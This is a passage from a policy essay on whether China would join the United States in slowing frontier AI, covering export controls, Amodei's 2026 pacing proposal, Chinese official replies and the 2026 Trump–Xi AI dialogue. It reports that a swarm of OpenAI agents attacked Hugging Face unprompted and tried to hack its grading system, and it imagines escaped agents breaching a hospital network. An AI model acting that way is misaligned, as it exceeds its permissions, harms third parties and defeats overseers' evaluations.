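The same post makes the best case for taking official language seriously. Xi had called for early risk warning and emergency response, so the post proposed that Beijing carry out his instruction by requiring frontier companies to write safety policies. Officials could support such a rule without appearing to copy a foreign one. The Carnegie Endowment saw something similar in CnAISDA, which Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risk helped create, and thought ideas about AI safety could spread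 between political systems without a treaty. These are better reasons to expect more Chinese safety rules than to expect limits on development.

### The advantage of being behind

China may also want restraint because it trails the United States. A pause would stop the American lead from growing, and China would give up less progress because its companies lack the chips to go much faster anyway. Bengio said China wanted talks even more than the United States did, because the leading models were American.

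How much China would gain depends on the kind of limit. MIRI's draft treaty would ban any new training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that many, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so developers in both countries would have to stay below a level they had already passed. An American company with ten times as many chips as a Chinese rival would get little benefit from the extra chips in training. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead. A freeze that let each country keep its current share of computing power would be much less attractive to Beijing, because it would keep China permanently in second place.

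Sceptics doubt that China's interest in talks shows it is sincere. If a follower always wants the leader to slow down, China would show the same interest even if it only wanted to encourage American caution while its own companies caught up. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might draw level in only about six months.

Espionage would make this worse. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by American security analysts, judged that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier laboratory. If so, China might use American research in a secret project while American companies kept to the limit. The claim is sweeping and hard for outsiders to check, but even less theft than that would strengthen the case for inspection. Theft doesn't clearly justify racing, though, because the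 faster a penetrated laboratory advances, the more there is to steal from it.

China could be a good partner even if its motive is selfish, because a country that is behind and benefits from a cap has a continuing reason to respect it. That reason would weaken if China saw a chance to overtake the United States by cheating, which is when inspectors would matter most. China's position therefore makes it more likely to agree to a cap, but it also makes its statements less informative.

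### Is safety talk a way to get chips?

A more specific suspicion is that Beijing uses safety talks to try to loosen American export controls. It has raised the two together. According to The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024), early statements suggested that Chinese officials at the Geneva talks complained about chip controls, while the Americans raised China's possible misuse of AI.

Some supporters of an agreement would make this exchange openly. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes replacing Washington's unilateral hardware controls with joint governance on equal terms. The treaty would restrict development only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, was close. The timing is a weakness for the United States, since China would get relief from the controls early and accept limits later, if at all. Catherine Thorbecke wanted to keep the two subjects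 apart, writing in a column carried by Jewish World Review that existential risks "can't become bargaining chips".

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted chip controls for a different purpose. He announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, but his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a strategy in which a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority as a stick and the benefits of AI as a carrot, until its rivals were better off giving up the competition. This plan, which Tegmark quotes at length, didn't depend on whether Chinese safety statements were sincere, because the democracies would bargain after they had won a clear advantage.

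Tegmark replied that this strategy would virtually guarantee that China raced too, and that both sides would then cut corners. He is probably right that if a country is told it will have to accept its rival's terms, it has a strong incentive to keep that from happening. Amodei's defenders could answer that China would want the most powerful AI whatever Americans wrote, and that a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful. Who is right depends partly on whether the leader would spend that time on safety.

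China would want to buy chips whether it sincerely wanted mutual restraint or intended to race, so its complaints about chips are consistent with either motive. The terms it offered would reveal more about its intentions. If China accepted limits on AI training, checked by inspectors, in return for chips, both sides would give something up. If it offered only further talks, the United States would strengthen a competitor by selling it chips and get very little in return.

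### China's record on past promises

Several past agreements show how China has treated promises that were inconvenient to keep. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Chinese intrusions into American firms declined for a while, though the decline had begun before the agreement. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking the promise, and prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers that December. China denied the accusations.

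A trade agreement signed in January 2020 committed China to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, calculated that China bought none of that extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains some of the shortfall, but the targets were also unrealistic from the start.

The case of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, is more encouraging. China had agreed to stop producing it under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists noticed in 2018 that global emissions were rising again and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply. The violators were companies that the government could punish without much harm to its own interests, and foreigners could measure the gas from outside the country.

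A secret AI project would resemble hacking more than CFC-11 production, because it could be very valuable to the state and hard for outsiders to detect without inspectors. The record therefore gives little reason to rely on an unverified Chinese promise to limit frontier AI, but it doesn't show that China would break a promise that others could verify.

American promises deserve similar doubts. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether an AI agreement would outlast the president who signed it.

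Enforcement inside China is a separate problem. *Local detours on a narrow path* concludes that a treaty proposed by the campaign group ControlAI would probably struggle there because it is based on unrealistic assumptions about how one-party systems work. Western plans often rely on independent regulators, courts or whistleblowers to expose a violation by the state. A treaty with China would have to rely more on foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies.

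### Did Americans talk the race into being?

Another argument for hope is that Americans overstate the race. American companies and politicians describe a contest to reach AGI first, although Beijing's plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Talk of a race encourages the United States to go faster, which could convince Chinese leaders that they must do the same. If so, Americans could improve the odds of restraint by describing the situation more accurately.

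Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used the story of a race with China. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would put America behind China. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that this framing has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home.

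The evidence about China is less dramatic. According to Transformer, the AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government hasn't pooled the country's computing power in one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require. However, Transformer's article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it doesn't independently support the case he and Loke made in The Wire China.

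A claim can be true even if companies profit from it. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres shortly after he called for a huge programme to build them, but his warning about China has to be judged on the evidence. China announced in 2017, before most of the American rhetoric, that it meant to become a world leader in AI by 2030. DeepSeek says openly that it wants to build AGI. American chip controls have also probably done more than any speech to persuade Beijing that it is in a contest, and they would remain even if Americans stopped using the word "race".

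Supporters can accept all this, because they need only show that the narrative makes matters worse. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it isn't racing now. Essays from Cambridge University, summarised in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, also describe it as potentially self-fulfilling. This is a sound reply to anyone who says America can't slow down because China never will, but it doesn't show that China would slow down if America did. Beijing would have to prefer joint restraint to winning, and we can't tell from American rhetoric whether it does.

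Xue Lan told an American audience that the story of a race between the United States and China was inaccurate, but he then described a global race to develop the best model that is also safe and reliable. He was speaking alongside Zeng Yi and Tegmark on a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders held in April 2026, transcribed in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Xue proposed cooperation in "safe zones" such as technical standards, which would not end that global race.

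### How the American turn changed the argument

When Washington stopped talking about safety in 2025, China began to look like the responsible power. It had signed the Paris statement that the United States refused to sign, and its leaders kept warning about loss of control while Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing" about safety. Much of the hopeful writing drew on this contrast. But China could be more willing than the United States to hold back and still not be willing enough to do it.

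The American turn also made Chinese statements weaker evidence of a willingness to hold back. Once Washington had given up the role of the responsible power, China could win friends by sounding responsible even if it was determined to race. In the earlier invented example, a statement about the dangers of AI raised from 30% to 39% the chance that a government was willing to hold back. If the diplomatic reward leads 85% of unwilling governments to make the statement, instead of 60%, the statement raises that chance only to about 31%. TC260's guidance is less open to this objection, because TC260 wrote it mainly for Chinese readers and strengthened it in September 2025, when Washington was offering nothing in return.

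The more serious effect was on reciprocity. In May 2024, the summary of *The State of AI Safety in China*, a Carnegie Council podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, called international coordination "quite possible". A year later, Tse regretted that talks had stopped. In an assurance game, a government willing to hold back still races if it expects the other to race, and the first line of the White House's Action Plan announced a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was in Shanghai when the plan came out. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

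Some of the damage was done before 2025. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also blame the decision to leave Chinese institutions out of the international network of AI safety institutes, which governments launched while Biden was president.

Public opinion might eventually push Washington back towards cooperation, but the evidence is thin. Tegmark told the Sanders panel that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. He didn't give the poll's wording, and few people would support anything described as uncontrolled. MIRI's draft cites a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But a researcher who sees a 10% risk may still oppose a limit or doubt that China would respect one. Neither figure compares Americans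 with Chinese people, who have reason to be careful about criticising national policy to a pollster.

Hostility to talks was still strong in Washington in the spring of 2026. A Washington Post editorial headline called Sanders's approach a dangerous "fantasy". Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard, although within months he was due to lead the American side in talks with China.

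David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who was also on the panel, thought governments had barely tried. He said nobody could convince him that the United States had gone to China and proposed that they stop together. Until Washington made such an offer, China's failure to propose a pause could mean either that it didn't want one or that it saw no partner for one.

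## How did Beijing answer the American calls for a slowdown in 2026?

In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for frontier AI to slow down, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that China would have to take part. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering" would only get in the way of governing AI. President Trump had dismissed the idea a day earlier. This episode is the closest there has been to a direct test of whether China would hold back, but it was a poor test because the proposal came from a company, not a government, and Amodei combined it with measures to slow China down more than the United States.

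### What Amodei proposed

Some of the pressure came from inside AI companies. In July, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American policy institute. Pacing means slowing or staging frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. IFP advised Washington to use its talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance.

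In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to, and had tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

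Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He said pacing didn't mean halting training.

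The third step depended on China, which he called the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI, but he was vague about what China would have to do. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, pointed out that even American companies hadn't agreed on what counts as a proper pace. The pace could be defined by a threshold for what models can do, a limit on computing power, or a rule about how much a company spends on new models compared with running its current ones. So China had no particular limit to accept or refuse.

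Amodei was much more specific about chips. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He believed these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026), Sputnik's reprint of a report by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

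A larger lead might give the United States time to be careful, but under the plan Chinese companies would slow down alongside American ones and then slow down further for lack of chips. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reported that some analysts already see export controls as a kind of pacing that the United States imposes on China alone.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argued that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib still wanted Washington to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. Anthropic's wider position gave Beijing more grounds for suspicion. Its paper on two scenarios for 2028 argued that democracies must lead in AI and that America's main task was to avoid squandering its advantage.

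### At the Security Council, and again in November

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. Roytburg reported that both described AI as a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules. Amodei wanted to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build systems to verify each other's promises, and after that a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again.

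These requests would have been easier for China to accept than pacing. A country can ban AI-designed weapons and report accidents while training new models as fast as it likes. Verification would have been harder to accept, because inspectors who learned to check a ban on weapons work could later help check a limit on training.

Amodei and Altman both published new essays on 30 November, and by then their companies had slowed some of their work. Anthropic was using the delay to its next training run to protect its model weights, clean up training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Amodei also wanted a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new AI capabilities and would let an American safety body block unsafe jumps in capability. Altman wrote that OpenAI's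 slowdown had come "at a real competitive cost". He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards.

Amodei's terms for China hadn't changed. The third step in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) was coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also ruled out a full pause, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

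### Washington refused first

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, before Amodei's first essay, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. On 13 September, Trump played down the companies' calls, said the United States was ahead of China, and added that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Associated Press' *China rejects Anthropic CEO's call to curb its AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry first commented the next day, after the American government had made clear that it wasn't offering what Amodei had proposed.

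Bessent's reason depends on what China would do, as in an assurance game, while Trump's fits the prisoner's dilemma because it applies whatever China does. Trump repeated his reason when a reporter asked about the companies' calls, saying, "We're leading China in AI... and frankly I want to keep it that way" (AFP, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026). That month he also called fears of human extinction from AI a "hoax".

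On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi Jinping, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, exactly where it was, and added, "That is China's position also." If he was right, neither leader wanted new limits. But Trump had his own reasons to claim that China agreed, and Xi spoke that day of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control.

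The companies couldn't easily coordinate a slowdown without the US government. American antitrust law may forbid competitors to agree to one. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the government would have to remove legal barriers to coordination and write the agreed limits into law so that no developer could ignore them. The industry was also divided, and Roytburg names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as one leader who disagreed with Amodei and Altman.

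The White House later shifted its position slightly. Amodei wrote in November that the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence had encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators. Such steps are a way to check what companies do, but they don't commit the United States to a slower pace.

### The Chinese replies, from the ministry to the newspapers

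| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Standing | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 August | Yuyuantantian, a social media account | Tied to the state broadcaster | American companies must face the same rules before real talks |
| 13 September | Global Times | State newspaper | The plan is a "Cold War playbook" |
| 13 September | Chen Yixin | Minister of state security | AI poses six kinds of risk |
| 14 September | Guo Jiakun | Foreign ministry spokesman | Fearmongering obstructs governance |
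| Mid-November | *Qiushi* | The Party's theory journal | AI could come to threaten human survival |
| 2 December | Gao Wen, Gong Ke | Senior AI experts | Don't hold back development |

Guo gave the Chinese government's only formal reply to the companies' calls. He said that fearmongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he also called on all parties to promote the open and inclusive development of AI.

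Many people took Guo's remarks as a refusal to slow down. Rao (2026) titled his article *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that Beijing had rejected the idea. That's a fair inference, since a government that liked the proposal would have said something good about it. But the remarks quoted by Xinhua and Associated Press are about fear and confrontation. Guo didn't say in them that China would never limit the speed of development, which left his government room to change its mind.

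State media were blunter. In an editorial on 13 September, Global Times said that Amodei's essay looked like a plan for global safety but was "packed with containment provisions targeting China". The paper interviewed three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, said it was contradictory to admit that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said technology companies gain in the short term by making AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is.

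Americans made some of the same criticisms. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. These facts make Chinese suspicion easier to understand, but they don't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger, because a company can profit from a limit that is also good for everyone else.

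Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". This is probably a mix-up, because the ministry had used almost the same words on 9 September, three days before the essay came out, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It was responding to American accusations that Chinese companies were distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. The dispute over distillation helps explain the mood in Beijing, but the ministry's remark shouldn't count as a second official rejection of pacing.

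The most useful Chinese text for judging what Beijing wanted came out before Amodei's essay. In it, the social media account Yuyuantantian set a condition for "substantive" talks on AI, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The United States had to prove that its own companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Two weeks later, Amodei offered to let outsiders audit Anthropic, which was part of what the account had asked for. The account can't speak for the government, but its condition suggests that some people close to the state wanted reciprocity and not just an end to the conversation.

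### Chen Yixin's six risks

A day after Amodei's essay came out, Chen's appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC published Framework 3.0 the next day. Chen is very unlikely to have written his essay as a reply, but he was thinking about the same companies. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

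Besides political security, his list covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, espionage and leaked data, American technology controls and monopolies, algorithmic decisions in "social governance", and the effects of AI on war. A slower pace might reduce some of these dangers, such as automated hacking, but Chinese companies would like to solve the problem of American controls by getting more chips.

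In the translation by Cowhig (2026), Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and wants China to mobilise resources nationwide, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. An official who thinks this way could support strict controls on what AI does inside China, and even an agreement with Washington on hacking, but he would probably see slower progress at the frontier as a lost opportunity.

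Fear of American models can lead a government to support a slowdown or to develop its own models. If Chen believes that Claude Mythos endangers Chinese power stations, he has reason to want Anthropic to slow down, but also to want a Chinese model that can find the stations' weaknesses first.

### Chinese experts did not all say the same thing

On 2 December, Chinese experts gave more detailed replies to the American essays at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Faisal, who draws on the South China Morning Post. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought the speed of development should depend on evidence and markets rather than on a handful of company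 chiefs.

In Faisal's report, neither man based his argument on chip controls. Gao's objection would apply even to a plan that treated both countries the same, so it is stronger evidence of opposition to slowing down itself than anything Guo said. But both men are advisers or scholars who don't make policy, and they left more room for mutual restraint than their slogans suggest.

Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own objectives. These are among the systems safety researchers fear most, and a strict rule against them could stop some frontier projects. Gong compared AI safety with civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety requirements. Regulators don't let an airliner carry passengers until its maker has shown that it is safe, and the same approach to AI would sometimes mean delaying a system's release.

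Xue Lan, the Tsinghua scholar and government adviser who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that leading companies might not know in advance when a model would go beyond the boundaries they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because regulators can't restrict only the systems that will break their limits if nobody can identify them beforehand. They would have to hold back a wider group until tests improved, which is close to Amodei's argument for pacing, though Xue did not draw that conclusion.

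Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, told The Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government agreed on more than people might assume, according to The News International. For example, both had warned about AI that improves itself. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that the two countries were developing a shared and more realistic view of the risks, and that this made cooperation more urgent. He also said China feared that "security" might be used to restrict its technology.

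Open support for a slowdown, like Zeng Yi's, is rare in China, but others' silence is weak evidence that they oppose one. Kevin Xu, an American investor, told AFP that arguments about AI safety don't "go viral in public in China" as they do in the United States. Censorship also gives people a reason to keep quiet.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In mid-November, between Guo's remark and the Hong Kong forum, *Qiushi* warned that AI could eventually threaten human survival. The Party's Central Committee publishes the journal, and officials read it to learn how the leadership thinks. An article's authority depends on who wrote it. One by Xi is effectively an instruction, while one by a scholar mainly shows that the editors considered the view acceptable.

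Two months after the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering, a leading Party journal told its Chinese readers something quite similar to what Amodei had told Americans. Even if the warning was only the journal's own view, it weakens the case that Beijing thinks the danger is an American invention. It also fits Sheehan and Singer's suggestion that Beijing might be starting to mean its safety language.

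Sceptics can reply that warnings are easy to issue, and that the similar one in Framework 3.0 didn't require any company to stop training. *Qiushi* therefore adds to the evidence of concern, but it would be stronger evidence of restraint if ministries began to cite it when rejecting projects.

### Did Beijing reject slowing down, or only this plan?

A government willing to hold back might still have refused Amodei's terms. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 governments are willing. If 70% of the willing governments and 95% of the unwilling ones would reject a plan that kept them in second place, then 210 willing and 665 unwilling governments refuse. A refusal therefore lowers the chance that a government is willing only from 30% to 24%. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show why the refusal is only weak evidence that Beijing is unwilling to hold back.

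By the same standard, Trump's refusal is stronger evidence of unwillingness than Beijing's answer. The plan would have kept the United States ahead, so a willing American government had less reason to turn it down. If the chance that the government was willing was 30% beforehand, and 30% of willing governments in that position would refuse compared with 90% of unwilling ones, the refusal would lower that chance to about 13%. The comparison is a little unfair to Washington, because Amodei wanted American companies to start slowing down before China had agreed to anything.

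Singer thought China's answer probably reflected its rivalry with the United States rather than a permanent position, and that it might change as Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, was more doubtful. He said Beijing regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and won't endanger it after spending years catching up. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told AFP that Beijing sees AI as something like electricity or the car, very useful and "ultimately manageable through regulation". A government that believes this will regulate AI as it spreads and see no reason to wait.

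The clearest evidence of who is right would be China's answer to an offer from the American government, rather than a company, that limited both countries and didn't tighten chip controls. If Beijing refused that as well, it would be hard to blame the refusal on the terms. Such an offer may not come soon. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) found American chip policy undecided between making deals with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and called a middle course more likely. That course would let Beijing keep citing containment.

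Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised, so Beijing can now act on the condition Yuyuantantian set in August. If more American companies accept such audits and China still won't discuss equivalent audits of its own developers, the condition was probably an excuse.

Singer's prediction can also be tested, because Chinese models such as Kimi K3 have already shown dangerous behaviour. If a regulator made a company delay its next model after such behaviour, it would be doing much of what Amodei had asked for without any American plan. The same would be true if a regulator turned Gao's exception for systems that change their own objectives into a binding rule. Beijing could also state its terms for slowing down. By early December it had let its media set conditions for talks, but it hadn't named any for a slowdown.

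## What did the two governments agree at their 2026 summits?

Both governments turned down the companies' calls for a slowdown while setting up official talks on AI. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May 2026, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open an incident channel, a direct line for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government promised to limit how fast or how far it develops AI.

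### Beijing, 14 May

Neither government mentioned AI in its official account of the Beijing talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), covers trade, Taiwan, Ukraine and the Middle East. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit lists Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards to manage trade and investment.

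The leaders had discussed AI, though. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said five days later that they had held constructive exchanges on it and agreed on talks between the two governments. The White House hadn't announced this, so Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* pieced together the American view from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

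Bessent, who led for the United States, had the narrower aim of a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. He also thought the two countries would not be holding such talks if China were ahead, David Lawder of Reuters reported, and he expected to take "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to the rest of the world.

Chinese scholars wanted a more equal arrangement. Concordia AI's newsletter collected their views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would not accept "being folded passively into" safety frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposed smaller projects, such as joint exercises, shared terminology and a way to communicate about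 AI incidents. The last of these is close to what the leaders agreed in September.

Bessent's aim could have made the negotiations much harder, because the surest way to keep a powerful model away from criminals is not to publish its weights, and many leading Chinese companies publish theirs. Cai warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models, and Brookings advised both governments to leave open-source policy out of the talks. Neither government mentioned open-source policy when it announced the results in September.

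### Four months to the first talks

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took more than 18 weeks to begin. Before the Beijing summit, Washington had been waiting for Beijing to name Bessent's counterpart, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the two governments were preparing the first official talks of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

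The talks took place on 20 September in New York, during a round of trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) contains only one sentence about AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

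This was a change from the Geneva talks of 2024. According to Geopolitechs, China's foreign ministry led its side there, with support from the CAC and other agencies that work on AI, while the National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' confidence, which the diplomats in Geneva arguably lacked. But they are not AI specialists, and a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI talks. Brookings had recommended sending technical experts along with senior officials and keeping export controls out of the talks. Excluding export controls is difficult in a forum that exists to settle trade disputes.

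### Washington: two versions of one agreement

Trump and Xi sounded far apart on AI when they met on 24 September. In his post about leaving AI "exactly where it is", Trump added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Xi's words as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries. Xi's words are also compatible with Trump's post, because a government can insist on human control without changing the speed of development.

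The governments published their results over the following two days. The table compares the White House's wording, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the wording in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
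| Purpose | "Exchange views on risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The texts match on everything of substance, which is good evidence that both governments accepted the dialogue and the channel. They differ on what to call the technology. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House said the leaders had agreed to call it super intelligence. China's list of eight results includes a lease of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta but no agreement about terminology, and it uses only the term AI. The name matters little, but the difference is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

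Washington also limited what the dialogue could become. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His statement didn't rule out a deal between the two countries, which is all that mutual restraint would need at first.

### What counts as an incident, and who has to report it?

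Suppose an American company is testing a swarm of AI agents, and some of them escape onto the internet and break into a Chinese hospital's network. OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face in July. Chinese investigators trace the attack to the United States and have to decide whether the American government is behind it. Xiao warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A call from Washington might prevent retaliation.

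The published texts don't oblige Washington to make that call. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The governments set no deadline for a report and named no office to send or receive one. If the break-in reached only an American network, as in July, Beijing might never hear of it.

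The American proposal seems to have been more definite than the result. In New York, Bessent proposed a notification mechanism for AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg, which suggests that one side would tell the other when an incident happens. The leaders agreed on a "communication channel", which only gives them a way to do so. They also dropped the reference to national security, or at least didn't publish it. The channel might therefore cover lesser incidents too, but each government can decide what to report.

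Both governments would have reasons to keep quiet. A report might reveal what an unreleased model can do, point to a weakness in the other country's computers, or amount to admitting responsibility for the damage. The channel also depends on companies telling their own authorities promptly, because governments can't report what they don't know.

Separately, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The memorandum could matter for AI if an accident involved a drone or a warship.

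### The Cold War hotline, and calls that China didn't take

Some people compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up that hotline in June 1963, because important messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban missile crisis. It carried typed text, not speech. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes heading towards the ship were going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

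The hotline made a misunderstanding less likely, but it didn't slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear warheads in 1963 and about 40,000 by the mid-1980s. Supporters of the AI channel can point to the ban on most nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union also signed in the summer of 1963. But the two countries had been negotiating that ban for years, and they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972.

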